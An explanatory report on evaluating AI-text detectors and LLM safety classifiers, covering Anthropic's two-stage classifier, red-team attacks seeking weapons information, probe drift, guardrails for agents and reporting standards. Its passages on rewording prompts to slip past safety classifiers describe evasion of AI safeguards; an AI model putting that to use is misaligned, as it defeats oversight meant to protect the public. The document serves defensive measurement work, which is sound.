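*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes a two-stage system at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. A probe, which is a simple formula applied to the numbers Claude computes internally as it writes, scores every exchange with almost no extra computation. When the probe's score is high, a separate language model also scores the exchange, and the system bases its decision on a weighted average of the two scores. The index test therefore includes both stages, their thresholds, and the version of Claude the probe runs on.

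The target condition is harder to define. For its cybersecurity classifiers, Anthropic sorts requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware, help attackers far more than defenders.
- High-risk dual-use work includes testing a client's network by trying to break into it. Anthropic intends to block this too until it can limit access to people it trusts.
- Low-risk dual-use requests mostly serve defence. The classifiers allow many of them and block a large fraction.
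- Benign requests include fixing known flaws in code, and any block is probably a false positive.

A legitimate break-in test differs from a crime in who does it and with whose permission, and the request itself may not reveal either. Blocking an authorized tester is correct if the classifier's target condition is "a high-risk request" but a false positive if it is "a person who intends harm". AI-polished abstracts raised the same problem for text detectors.

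The reference standard differs for missed attacks and false positives. Developers usually measure sensitivity on attacks they have commissioned and graded. For ordinary traffic they often have no labels, so they assume that nearly all of it is harmless and count the flags as false positives.

### One harmful request in 10,000

Suppose a classifier has a sensitivity of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.5%, and one request in 10,000 is harmful.

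| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 5,000 | 5,095 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 994,900 | 994,905 |
| Total | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |

Only 95 of the 5,095 flags are correct, a positive predictive value of about 1.9%. The likelihood ratio for a flag is 190, more than twice that of the essay detector, but by Bayes' rule it raises the odds only from 1:9,999 to about 1:53.

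Whether it is good enough for 1.9% of flags to be correct depends on what the system does with a flag. By the cost rule for thresholds, acting on a flag is worthwhile if missing a harmful request is more than 53 times as bad as acting against a harmless one. Sending flagged requests to a second check easily meets that condition, because a harmless user loses at most a little time. Suppose a slower classifier reads the 5,095 flagged requests, confirms 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the rest. The system then blocks 90 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones, so 64% of its blocks are correct. It misses 10 harmful requests instead of 5, but the slower classifier reads only 0.5% of the traffic.

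As with two text detectors, the second check helps less if both classifiers make the same mistakes. Cunningham and colleagues found less agreement between the scores of the probe and a separate classifier than between the scores of two separate classifiers. They measured this on attempted attacks, so the result is better evidence about shared misses than shared false alarms.

Closing an account after a single flag would be much harder to justify, because in the example it would punish someone for each of 5,000 harmless requests. Requiring several flags before a ban would protect most users, but not people such as toxicologists, whose ordinary work resembles what the classifier is built to detect. They would be flagged repeatedly, like students whose writing style sets off a detector.

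### Fallbacks and bans

Some systems respond to a flag with something between a second check and a ban. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that when a biology classifier flags a request to Claude Fable 5, a less capable model answers instead. The company launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked because it judged that misuse could be catastrophic. It deliberately blocks some harmless requests as a "safety margin", which it made much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. Many of these false positives therefore result from Anthropic's decision about what to block.

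In August 2026, an update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Anthropic had rewritten the rules that define harmful content, exempting many benign uses in detail, and retrained the classifier on the new rules. The reduction may therefore come partly from a narrower target condition and partly from better discrimination. Anthropic also checked that the new version still generally catches harmful and dual-use research requests, but the announcement doesn't include the classifier's sensitivity before and after the change.

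Figures on bans are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 11.4 million banned accounts for January to June 2026 and 398,000 appeals, of which 42,000 (10.6%) succeeded. Appeals reversed 0.37% of bans. Neither percentage is a classifier's error rate, since Anthropic also bans accounts for reasons such as registration from an unsupported country. The appeals process also reviews only bans that people appeal, which creates the same partial verification problem as a school that investigates only flagged students.

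In the previous half-year, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, or 3.3% of those appealed. About 3.5% of banned users appealed in both periods, but the success rate of appeals tripled. That could mean that more of the bans were mistaken, that reviewers became more lenient, or that the reasons for bans changed.

### A month of real traffic

Cunningham and colleagues ran their two-stage system on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. This was a "shadow deployment", meaning that the system scored real requests without affecting what users received. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of requests.

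This 0.05% is a flag rate, because nobody established which of the flagged requests were harmful. The false positive rate still can't be much above 0.05%, which is a tenth of the rate in the example. At that flag rate, at most a fifth of the refusals were correct if one request in 10,000 sought help with the weapons this classifier covers, and at most 2% were correct if one in 100,000 did.

The paper compares this result with the 0.38% in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which describes the system's predecessor. The older figure is an increase of about 19 refusals in 5,000 sampled conversations, while the new one is measured per request. When Cunningham and colleagues built their own version of the older design, it refused 0.073% of production traffic, so the like-for-like improvement is about a third. Two intermediate designs refused even less, 0.036% and 0.038%. The final system's clearer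 advantage is that it needs about a fortieth of the computing of one of those designs.

To obtain harmful cases, the researchers paid people to attack the system. Participants tried to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models wrote a marking scheme for each question and graded the answers. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards.

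In about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,736 hours, participants found no attack that worked on all eight questions and one that worked on more than five. The older design had 13 such failures in 695,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 failures on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. The difference in robustness could therefore be due to chance, especially as attempts by the same person aren't independent. The search also can't rule out attacks its participants missed. Experts outside the paid programme broke one of the intermediate designs on all the questions, although nobody in the programme had.

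### When the model underneath changes

A probe reads the internal numbers of one model, so replacing that model can alter the probe's scores even if the probe is unchanged. Shire and Kim (2026) measured the size of this effect in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*. They trained probes on openly available models and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts. They then replaced the model with an updated one, kept the probe and threshold, and ran the same prompts again.

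The researchers did this for 16 updates and tested two of them on a second dataset, which gave 18 cases. In one group of nine, all but one case involved turning a raw language model into one trained to follow instructions. The false positive rate at least doubled in eight of the nine. The other nine cases mostly involved newer versions or later training stages of instruction-following models, which is closer to what a company replacing its chatbot would do. The rate at least doubled in two of these and fell by more than half in one. The two groups also differed in how the researchers formatted the prompts, so the type of update may not explain the whole difference.

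| | Before the update | After the update |
|---|---|---|
| Largest rise: false positive rate | 1.01% | 15.12% |
| Same case: harmful prompts caught | 39.6% | 79.1% |
| Same case: AUC | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Case that became too lenient: harmful prompts caught | 73.8% | 36.5% |
| Same case: AUC | 0.978 | 0.973 |

An update that raises every score equally leaves their order unchanged, so the AUC stays the same even though many more harmless prompts cross the fixed threshold. A team that monitored only the AUC would have missed both the sharp increase in false alarms in one case and the loss of half the detections in the other.

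Resetting the threshold needed no new labels. Shire and Kim ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through each updated model and chose a new threshold that 1% of them exceeded. In the nine cases where they report the result, the false positive rate returned to within 2% of its target. Sensitivity did not always recover. In the case where the false positive rate had risen most, the probe caught 39.6% of harmful prompts before the update and 35.1% after the reset, so it had lost some of its ability to separate harmful from harmless prompts.

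The researchers also evaluated warning signs for this problem as diagnostic tests. Estimating the new false positive rate from stored harmless prompts caught 92% of the damaging changes and correctly cleared 90% of the others. A rule based on the fall in AUC caught 2%. These percentages cover probes at many layers of the models, not only the 18 main cases. The models had at most 9 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in the much larger models that companies deploy.

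### Noticing a change in the traffic

The requests can change as well as the model, and a classifier in use rarely receives the true answers that would reveal a loss of accuracy. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested an alarm that needs only the classifier's scores. It compares the latest 100 or 200 scores with the same number from the start of the stream, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic:

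D = the largest value of |F_recent(x) − F_start(x)| over all scores x

Here F(x) is the share of scores at or below x. The alarm sounds when D exceeds a limit set using streams in which nothing changes.

Leong applied the alarm to four classifiers, including Meta's Llama Guard 3 and Google's ShieldGemma, using streams constructed offline. Each stream had 500 harmless prompts followed by 300 of a different kind, such as paraphrased harmful requests or prompts from public collections of attacks. A run was valid if the alarm sounded only after the change and stayed silent on a paired control stream that had no change. Of 800 runs, 694 (86.8%) were valid. The alarm sounded on 45 control streams (5.6%), ranging from 2.0% to 9.5% across classifiers.

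The alarm eventually sounded in all 800 runs, so the 86.8% is the share of valid runs, not a sensitivity. The 106 invalid runs all had a false alarm, either before the change or on the control stream. The control streams all used the same 500 prompts, which had also helped to set the alarm's limit, so the 5.6% false-alarm rate is not an independent estimate. Even at that rate, a service with a million requests a day would have about 110 false alarms daily if it treated every 500 requests as a new stream.

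Real traffic would probably be harder to monitor. When Leong tested one classifier on harmless prompts from five sources, false alarms were 5.4 times as common until the limit was recalculated on similar traffic. The changes were also extreme, from entirely harmless prompts to mostly harmful ones. In a simulation of partial changes, the alarm detected them reliably only when they affected at least a fifth of the traffic. It would almost certainly miss a rise in harmful requests from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000. The alarm also responds to any change in the scores, whether or not the classifier has become less accurate.

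### Accuracy and benefit

An accurate medical test doesn't necessarily benefit patients. A scan may reliably find a slow-growing tumour, but patients gain nothing if treatment doesn't change the outcome, and unnecessary treatment may harm them. Researchers therefore also run trials that randomly assign people to have the test or not, and compare their health afterwards.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison for AI agents, which carry out tasks by taking a series of actions. A predictive guardrail uses a model to forecast an action's consequences before the agent takes it. The researchers ran agents without forecasts, with forecasts the agents could consult or ignore, and with a guardrail that blocked actions it predicted to be unsafe. The table compares agents without forecasts to agents with the blocking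 guardrail. Safety and completion scores run from 0 to 100.

| Agent's model | Safety score, digital tasks | Completion score, digital tasks | Simulated household tasks completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 | 23.0% → 22.4% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 | 20.4% → 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 | 28.3% → 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 | 27.5% → 26.0% |

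Blocking raised the safety score of all four agents on digital tasks, but only Gemini completed more household tasks safely. It also used 6.3 times as many tokens on digital tasks. Optional forecasts lowered the safety scores of Qwen and GLM.

Accurate forecasts don't account for all of the improvement in safety. Zhao and colleagues also gave Qwen altered forecasts, which served the purpose of a placebo in a drug trial. When irrelevant text replaced the forecasts, Qwen's safety score rose another 3.5 points and its completion score fell by 10.5. With inverted forecasts, safety reached 90.1, but completion fell to 13.7, and an agent that accomplishes so little has few opportunities to do harm.

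Overall accuracy was also a poor measure of the forecasts, because it could stay high while a model missed many risky actions, as it can for the program that never flags an essay.

The attacks on Anthropic's system come closer to measuring benefit than a test on labelled prompts does, because they show whether an attacker obtained a useful answer. They don't measure whether blocking that answer prevents harm, which also depends on what the attacker could learn from other models or published sources.

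### Where the comparison with medicine fails

A user can reword a blocked request and try again, whereas a patient can't keep changing a blood sample until it tests negative. If a classifier with 95% sensitivity missed requests independently, the chance that at least one of ten harmful requests would get through would be about 40%. Users also learn from refusals, so sensitivity on a fixed collection of old attacks may be a poor guide to sensitivity on new ones. That is a reason to measure how much effort a successful attack takes, as Cunningham and colleagues did. Retrying leaves a trail of flags, though, and a reviewer who sees them all has more evidence than any single flag provides.

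Sensitivity is also hard to measure on ordinary traffic because harmful requests are so rare. In the example, reviewers would have to read a million requests to find 100 harmful ones. If the classifier caught 95 of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would still run from 89% to 98%. A random check of the unflagged requests would find only about one harmful request in 200,000.

Disagreement about what is harmful makes this worse. Anthropic points out that making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, so the same question could come from a vaccine researcher or from someone planning an attack. Suppose reviewers mislabel just 0.1% of harmless requests as harmful. They would then label 1,100 of the million requests harmful, when only 100 were. If the reviewers' mistakes were unrelated to the classifier's, the classifier would flag about 100 of the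 1,100, and its measured sensitivity would be 9% instead of 95%. In the class of a thousand essays, the same rate of mislabelling would have added only about one false case to the 100 real ones.

Finally, sensitivity counts every miss equally, although some harmful requests could do far more harm than others. Anthropic's draft scale for attacks on its cybersecurity safeguards has five levels, each several times as serious as the one below. Suppose 99 of the 100 harmful requests could each cause one unit of harm and the other could cause 1,000. A classifier that caught the 99 and missed the other would have a sensitivity of 99% but would miss 91% of the potential harm.

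## What a detector evaluation should report

Readers can catch the errors described above only if evaluators publish enough detail about their tests. In medicine, STARD-AI lists what researchers should report about a study, and QUADAS-3 helps readers judge how far to trust a result. Nobody requires detector companies to use either, and some have advertised little more than an accuracy figure. In 2025, the US government took action over one such figure.

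### Workado's advertised accuracy

The Federal Trade Commission enforces American law against deceptive advertising. Its *Complaint* concerns Workado, an Arizona company that sold a text detector for $49 a month, mainly to marketers and other writers. Workado advertised that the detector was 98.3% accurate and had been trained on blog posts, essays and Wikipedia entries. In fact, students in Norway had built the underlying model for an undergraduate thesis and trained it only on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT. The 98.3% came from their tests on academic text. On other kinds of text, their best accuracy was 74.5%, and the model caught only 53.2% of the AI texts.

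The FTC's April 2025 press release announcing the case reports the product's 53.2% sensitivity on general text as 53% accuracy, and quotes an official who said the product "did no better than a coin toss". If the students tested equal numbers of human and AI texts, and the sensitivity and overall accuracy figures come from the same test, the specificity was about 96%. A flag would then have a likelihood ratio of about 13, compared with 1 for a coin toss. The complaint's comparison is narrower and easier to defend. It concerns marketers who want to know whether a detector would catch their AI-written copy, and a tool that misses nearly half of such copy is of little use to them.

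Workado settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC approved the final order in August 2025. Under the *Decision and Order*, the company may not advertise how well a detector of AI text or images works unless it has reliable evidence. It must keep its test data and protocols, a record of how it avoided overlap between training and test data, and its reasons for thinking the test data suit the expected use. It must also keep any confusion matrices, which are tables of correct and incorrect verdicts like the one for the thousand essays.

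The order doesn't require Workado to publish any of this. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) described a duty to post a summary of the evidence online within a day of making a claim. The final order contains no such duty, although its first provision still refers to such a duty by title. Two advocacy groups asked the FTC to require independent testing, and one also wanted Workado to disclose its detectors' efficacy on its website. The FTC declined, replying that the order already addressed the problem. The order, which binds only Workado, lets regulators inspect the evidence but gives customers no right to see it.

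### What STARD-AI adds to STARD 2015

*The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and colleagues, 2025) added 18 new or modified items to STARD 2015. More than 240 people took part in the consensus process. *AUDIT-AI*, a study protocol that follows the guideline, counts 14 of them as new and 4 as revised. Some items share a number, so the full checklist has 40 numbered items.

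Most of the additions apply easily to detectors. Authors must state where their data came from, who labelled it and how they processed it before the test. For a detector, that means naming the archive of old essays, the language models and prompts that produced the AI texts, and anything the evaluators trimmed. Authors must also describe who will use the test and how much expertise those users need. A detector that an experienced misconduct officer can use safely may be unsuitable for a teacher who takes its score as a probability.

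Other new items concern fairness, commercial interests and whether the condition is as common in the data as it will be in use. The last item is whether outputs are stored and open to audit. Such records would help a student appealing against a flag after the detector has changed.

Many of the gaps in detector evaluations are not specific to AI. *The STARD reporting checklist*, from the EQUATOR Network, shows that the 2015 version already covered thresholds chosen in advance, unclear results, missing data, sample size, full counts and funding.

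### Judging an estimate with QUADAS-3

A study can report everything and still be badly designed. *Appraising Artificial Intelligence Studies in Dental and Maxillofacial Imaging* (Kachmar, Mikhlin and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates three questions: whether a study reported enough, whether its methods could have distorted the result (risk of bias), and whether the result fits the reader's own situation (applicability). Reporting checklists such as STARD-AI cover only the first.

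Epoch AI's human passages, which are by well-known authors, illustrate the difference between bias and applicability. If a detector had trained on those passages, its measured false positive rate would be biased, because it would be too low even for other well-known authors. If the detector had not trained on them, the rate could be correct for well-known authors but wrong for undergraduates. That would be a problem of applicability, which a larger sample of well-known authors would not solve.

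Whiting, Tomlinson and colleagues (2026), in *QUADAS-3*, set out six phases for reviewers who combine several studies:

1. State the question the review will answer.
2. Describe the ideal trial for that question.
3. Draw a diagram showing what happened to the participants in each study.
4. Choose the accuracy estimates to judge.
5. Rate each estimate for risk of bias and applicability.
6. Make an overall judgement.

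Reviewers rate the risk of bias in four domains: participants, index test, target condition and analysis. They rate applicability in the first three. With the previous version, QUADAS-2, reviewers gave each study one set of ratings, whereas with QUADAS-3 they give each estimate its own set. The University of Bristol, which hosts the tool, explains that the ideal trial, which need not be feasible, helps reviewers focus their assessment.

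### Appraising Epoch AI's test for undergraduate essays

Suppose that in December 2026 a university wants to use Pangram to choose undergraduate essays for a closer look. The university lets students use AI to correct grammar but not to write. In the ideal trial, researchers would run every essay submitted in one term through the current version of Pangram at the university's chosen setting. They would also find out exactly how each student had written the essay, without seeing Pangram's results.

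The table compares this ideal with Epoch AI's estimate of Pangram's false positive rate. The ratings are judgements, and another reviewer might reasonably change some of them.

| Domain | Risk of bias | Concern about applicability |
|---|---|---|
| Participants (here, the texts) | Unclear | High |
| Index test | Low | High |
| Target condition | Low | High |
| Analysis | Low | Not rated |

The risk of bias from the choice of texts is unclear because Pangram may have trained on some of the passages. The coding agent also kept only authors with at least five passages it could verify, which favours established writers. Applicability is a bigger problem, because the sample contains blogs, fiction and scientific papers but no student essays. Every passage is about 500 words long, whereas many undergraduate essays are several times as long.

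Epoch AI used Pangram's default verdict, so nobody could have improved the result by adjusting the threshold afterwards. It also named the version it tested, 3.3.2, so the university can see that the figure is out of date. Pangram retired that version in September, and the university would be buying its successor.

For the target condition, the passages' dates leave little doubt that people wrote them. But the university also permits AI-corrected grammar, so some honest students will submit essays that a chatbot has edited, and Epoch AI did not test edited text of this kind. The rating would be low for a university that banned all AI use, because its honest students would submit only unaided writing.

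The analysis included every passage, even two that failed to upload to Originality.ai, which the researchers scored again by hand. Using five passages per author makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it.

The miss rate for style imitations needs its own ratings. The researchers truncated GPT-5.5's overlong passages, then removed the last sentences of other passages so that missing endings would not identify GPT-5.5. This makes the comparison between models fairer, but students submit complete essays. A chatbot's conclusion may be one of the easier parts to recognize, so the trimming may have made detection harder. Students probably seldom supply five samples of their own work when they ask for an essay, so the miss rate may also be higher than it would be for ordinary cheating.

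Epoch AI's test therefore gives the university good reason to try Pangram, but it can't show the false positive rate for the university's own students. The university could estimate that rate by running Pangram on its old essays, including some it has asked a chatbot to correct.

### A checklist for detector evaluations

The checklist below is this report's synthesis, not a published standard. Most items have a counterpart in STARD-AI. The main exceptions are reporting predictive values at several prevalences and repeating tests after the detector changes.

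| Item | What to report | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Which texts or images users will check, and what they will do after a flag | A request for drafts can tolerate more false positives than an accusation can |
| Target condition | The rule that makes an item AI-made, with examples of permitted editing | In the logged texts that Dycke and colleagues collected, changing the rule tripled GPTZero's false positive rate |
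| Reference standard | How evaluators established the truth, and whether they had seen the detector's result | A panel that relies on the flag makes the detector look more accurate |
| Version and date | The product, version, settings and test dates, and any known overlap with training data | Retraining can change both error rates |
| Threshold | Its value, who chose it, and whether they chose it before seeing the results | Choosing the best threshold on the test items overstates accuracy |
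| Flow of items | How many items evaluators collected, excluded and could not score, and how many received each verdict, including "mixed" | Leaving out difficult items can improve the result |
| Counts and intervals | The number of human and AI items with each verdict, and intervals that allow for several items by one author | Percentages alone hide small samples |
| Group results | Counts for each relevant group, on comparable tasks | A low average can hide a high rate in one group |
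| Predictive values | The chance that a flag is right at several stated prevalences | Users may otherwise read the false positive rate as the share of flags that are wrong |
| Shift tests | Results for new AI models and for the genres, lengths, languages or image formats users will meet, with a date for retesting | Good results on familiar items may not carry over |
| Funding and interests | Who paid, who supplied free access, who chose the items, and who works for a detector company | Readers can look for choices that favoured one product |

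Evaluators should publish full counts because studies score "mixed" verdicts differently. Epoch AI treated a "mixed" verdict on an AI passage as a miss. Nakajima and Mizuno treated the corresponding verdict on an AI rewrite as a success, because they counted a miss only when Pangram called the text fully human. Either rule can be sensible, but results scored under different rules can't be compared directly.

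Suppose a detector gives these verdicts on the thousand-essay class:

| Verdict | AI wrote it | A student wrote it |
|---|---|---|
| "AI" | 78 | 7 |
| "Mixed" | 12 | 18 |
| "Human" | 6 | 845 |
| No score | 4 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

If only "AI" counts as a flag and unscored essays count as unflagged, sensitivity is 78% and the false positive rate is 0.8%. If "mixed" also counts as a flag and the evaluator drops unscored essays, sensitivity is 94% and the false positive rate is 2.9%. A company could advertise 94% sensitivity alongside a 0.8% false positive rate, although no single rule produces both. If the evaluation reports the full table, readers can apply the rule that matches their policy.

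The threshold item allows evaluators to report results at more than one setting. For their own detectors, Nakajima and Mizuno reported results at false positive rates of 5% and 0.5% as well as at their main setting of 1%. Readers who would accept more or fewer false accusations can use the results for another setting, while the main result still uses a threshold chosen without regard to how well the detector caught AI text.

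### Additional items for safety classifiers

Safety classifiers need the same information, along with some that a text detector's evaluation can leave out:

- The written rules that define harmful content, with their version, because narrower rules can reduce false positives on their own.
- The name and version of the AI model the classifier works with, and whether the classifier reads requests, answers or both.
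- The unit of every rate. If 0.05% of harmless requests set off a flag and the errors are independent, about 2% of harmless conversations with 40 requests will contain at least one.
- What happens after a flag. Evaluators should give separate error rates for a second check, a refusal and a ban, because these harm users to very different degrees.
- The effort behind any attack tests. This includes the attackers' expertise, pay, hours and number of attempts, whether they could see the classifier's verdicts, and how graders decided that an attack had succeeded.
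- The seriousness of the misses, since a single missed request could matter more than all the others.
- A comparison with the same system without the classifier, showing both the harmful answers that attackers obtained and the useful work that the system completed.

The last item is the hardest to supply because it requires a separate experiment. A developer could start by randomly assigning each paid attacker, and each task from a fixed set of ordinary tasks, to the system with or without the classifier. Comparing the results would show what the classifier adds to the model's own refusals.

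### Other proposals

Dycke and colleagues also recommend matching an evaluation to the detector's intended use. They advise keeping false positives low when the aim is to find any AI involvement, and maximizing AUC or F1 when the aim is to find texts that are mostly AI-written. The second recommendation is less convincing for a school, because students still need protection from being wrongly accused of submitting a mostly AI-written essay.

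*Prevalence Determines Precision* (Huang, Wan and Ou, 2026) proposes seven rules for a related problem. Researchers often run a detector over a large collection and use the texts it selects as a dataset. For example, someone studying the style of AI prose might collect every web page that a detector flags. People will have written some of those pages, and nobody can tell which ones from the dataset alone.

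They measured the effect on financial data, using official records as the ground truth. Their detector searched prices on three sets of dates and treated each sudden movement as a sign of an economic announcement. The sensitivity column is calculated from their published counts.

| Dates searched | Share with a real announcement | Sensitivity | Detections that were false |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Federal Reserve's meeting calendar | 100% | 90% | 0 of 126 |
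| First Friday of each month | 82% | 68% | 11 of 122 (9%) |
| Business days 6–16 of each month | 10.5% | 66% | 487 of 596 (82%) |

Only 18% of detections in the third set were correct, whereas averaging the first two results would suggest about 95%. Bayes' rule predicted 17.7% from the third set's own prevalence and sensitivity.

The Federal Reserve dates could not reveal the problem, because every date had a real announcement and a false positive was therefore impossible. The detector actually had a false positive rate of about 36%. Its threshold of ten standard deviations looked extremely strict, but a programming error compared price movements over two minutes with the variation over one second. For random price movements, the real threshold was

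10 / √120 = 0.91 standard deviations

A threshold's apparent strictness is therefore no substitute for measuring how often it flags human or harmless items.

Huang and colleagues ask researchers to report five quantities: prevalence, sensitivity, the false positive rate, the share of accepted items that are false, and the size of the false items relative to the real ones. The fifth is easy to overlook. In the original thousand-essay class, 9 of the 99 flagged essays were human. If those averaged 30% of the length of the AI essays, they would supply about 3% of the words in a dataset of flagged essays, but if they were three times as long as the AI essays, they would supply 23% and distort a study of vocabulary much more.

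Their second rule is to validate a detector on the collection where it will be used, or to calculate its predictive value from that collection's prevalence. The calculation is accurate only if sensitivity and the false positive rate are the same in that collection as in the one where they were measured. Huang and colleagues argue that both rates stay the same between collections, but in their own data sensitivity was 90% in one set and about two thirds in the others. An evaluator should therefore measure both rates in the collection where the detector will be used, if possible. Several of the other rules concern financial statistics and have no direct equivalent for text.

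Published estimates of how much text is AI-written often leave out these corrections. Visokay and colleagues compare their web study with earlier ones, including three from 2026 by Graphite, Dolezal and colleagues, and the Pew Research Center. They report that Graphite corrected for false positives, but that none of the three corrected for missed AI text or reported the uncertainty in its estimate.

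Security research has a similar gap. Kumar and Sahaym's *Ranking Is Not Deciding* (2026) surveyed 21 published evaluations of defences meant to protect AI systems from documents planted by attackers. It found that 12 did not report the false positive rate at the setting the defence would use. The paper's table marks only ten evaluations "no", so the 12 probably include one that reports a partial figure and one that reports only the intended rate. One of the other nine defences isn't a detector, so eight evaluations report the figure. The survey covers one specialized area, but the omission would be just as serious for any system that blocks harmless material.

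### Do reporting checklists work?

Medicine's experience suggests that a checklist alone would bring modest improvement. *Has the quality of reporting improved since it became mandatory to use the Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy?* examined 66 studies from 2015 and 2019 and found that the median number of STARD checklist items reported rose from 18 to 19.5 out of 29. The most useful table to report is a full table of test results against the truth. *Has the STARD statement improved the quality of reporting of diagnostic accuracy studies published in European Radiology?* found that the share of papers including one rose from 9.5% to 19.4% over the same period. These comparisons can't separate the checklist's effect from other changes in the field.

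Authors sometimes claim to follow a checklist without showing that they did. Kachmar and colleagues cite an analysis of this problem for CLAIM, a checklist for AI in medical imaging. Even a filled-in checklist can have large gaps. One copy of *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist*, for a study of sound recordings, has nine of its 48 entries blank, including those for sample size, fairness, funding and commercial interests. Some may not have applied, but a reviewer can at least see what to ask about.

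Good reporting also can't fix a weak design. *AI-guided additive scoring model for differential diagnosis of primary liver cancer* states that it follows STARD-AI's core principles, but the study included only 25 patients with each of two cancers. Even if a test identified all 25 patients with one of the cancers, its real sensitivity could be as low as 86%. Because the groups are the same size, the study's predictive values apply only where the two cancers are equally common. Readers can see both limits from the reported group sizes, but they need a tool like QUADAS-3 to judge how much the limits matter.

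*Mapping and Quality Appraisal of Artificial Intelligence Preferential Reporting Checklists, Items, Guidelines* lists STARD-AI's length as a possible barrier to its use, and warns that AI may change faster than the guideline. A university choosing a detector could start by asking the company for the intended use, the target condition, the version, the threshold and the full counts. If the company can't provide these, the rest of its evaluation will be hard to interpret.

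### Companies that disclose only part of the evidence

Detector companies have little reason to publish results that make their products look bad. They may also report more carefully on their own product than on a rival's. GPTZero compared three detectors on 9,960 passages and published the version number, error counts and a confusion matrix for its own detector. According to a note, only 6,879 predictions were processed for Originality.ai.

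The printed figures for Originality.ai don't fit that note. The 1,369 misses at a sensitivity of 81.3% imply about 7,300 AI passages, and the two false positives at a rate of 0.11% imply about 1,800 human ones. The total is about 9,100 passages, far more than 6,879. The mistake could be in the note or in the rates. Readers could not have noticed it without the error counts.

Outside researchers can supply many of the missing results by buying access to a detector and testing it, as Epoch AI did. But they can't find out what data the company trained it on, or whether the company tried several thresholds before choosing one. A university buying a detector could refuse to sign a contract unless the company disclosed these details and gave notice of every update. This would work better if several universities asked for the same information, since a small college may have little influence alone.

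### Disclosure and evasion

Publishing a detector's weaknesses could help people evade it. A student who reads that a detector misses half of one language model's scientific prose can switch to that model. A detailed account of a successful attack on a safety classifier could cause much more harm.

Keeping a text detector's threshold secret gives less protection than it may seem to, because a student with access to the detector can keep rewording an essay until the flag disappears. Attackers can reword prompts in the same way to get past a safety classifier. Error rates and sample sizes help an attacker much less than working prompts do, so evaluators can usually publish those figures and withhold the prompts.

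In its item on data and code, STARD-AI asks authors to explain any restrictions on reuse, so they can follow it without releasing everything. Withholding some test essays also keeps them out of companies' training data, but it prevents outsiders from checking the labels or looking for flaws in the sample. An evaluator could give the withheld essays to an independent auditor and publish the auditor's findings, along with the number of essays withheld and the reason. The developer of a safety classifier could fix a weakness before publishing a general description of it.
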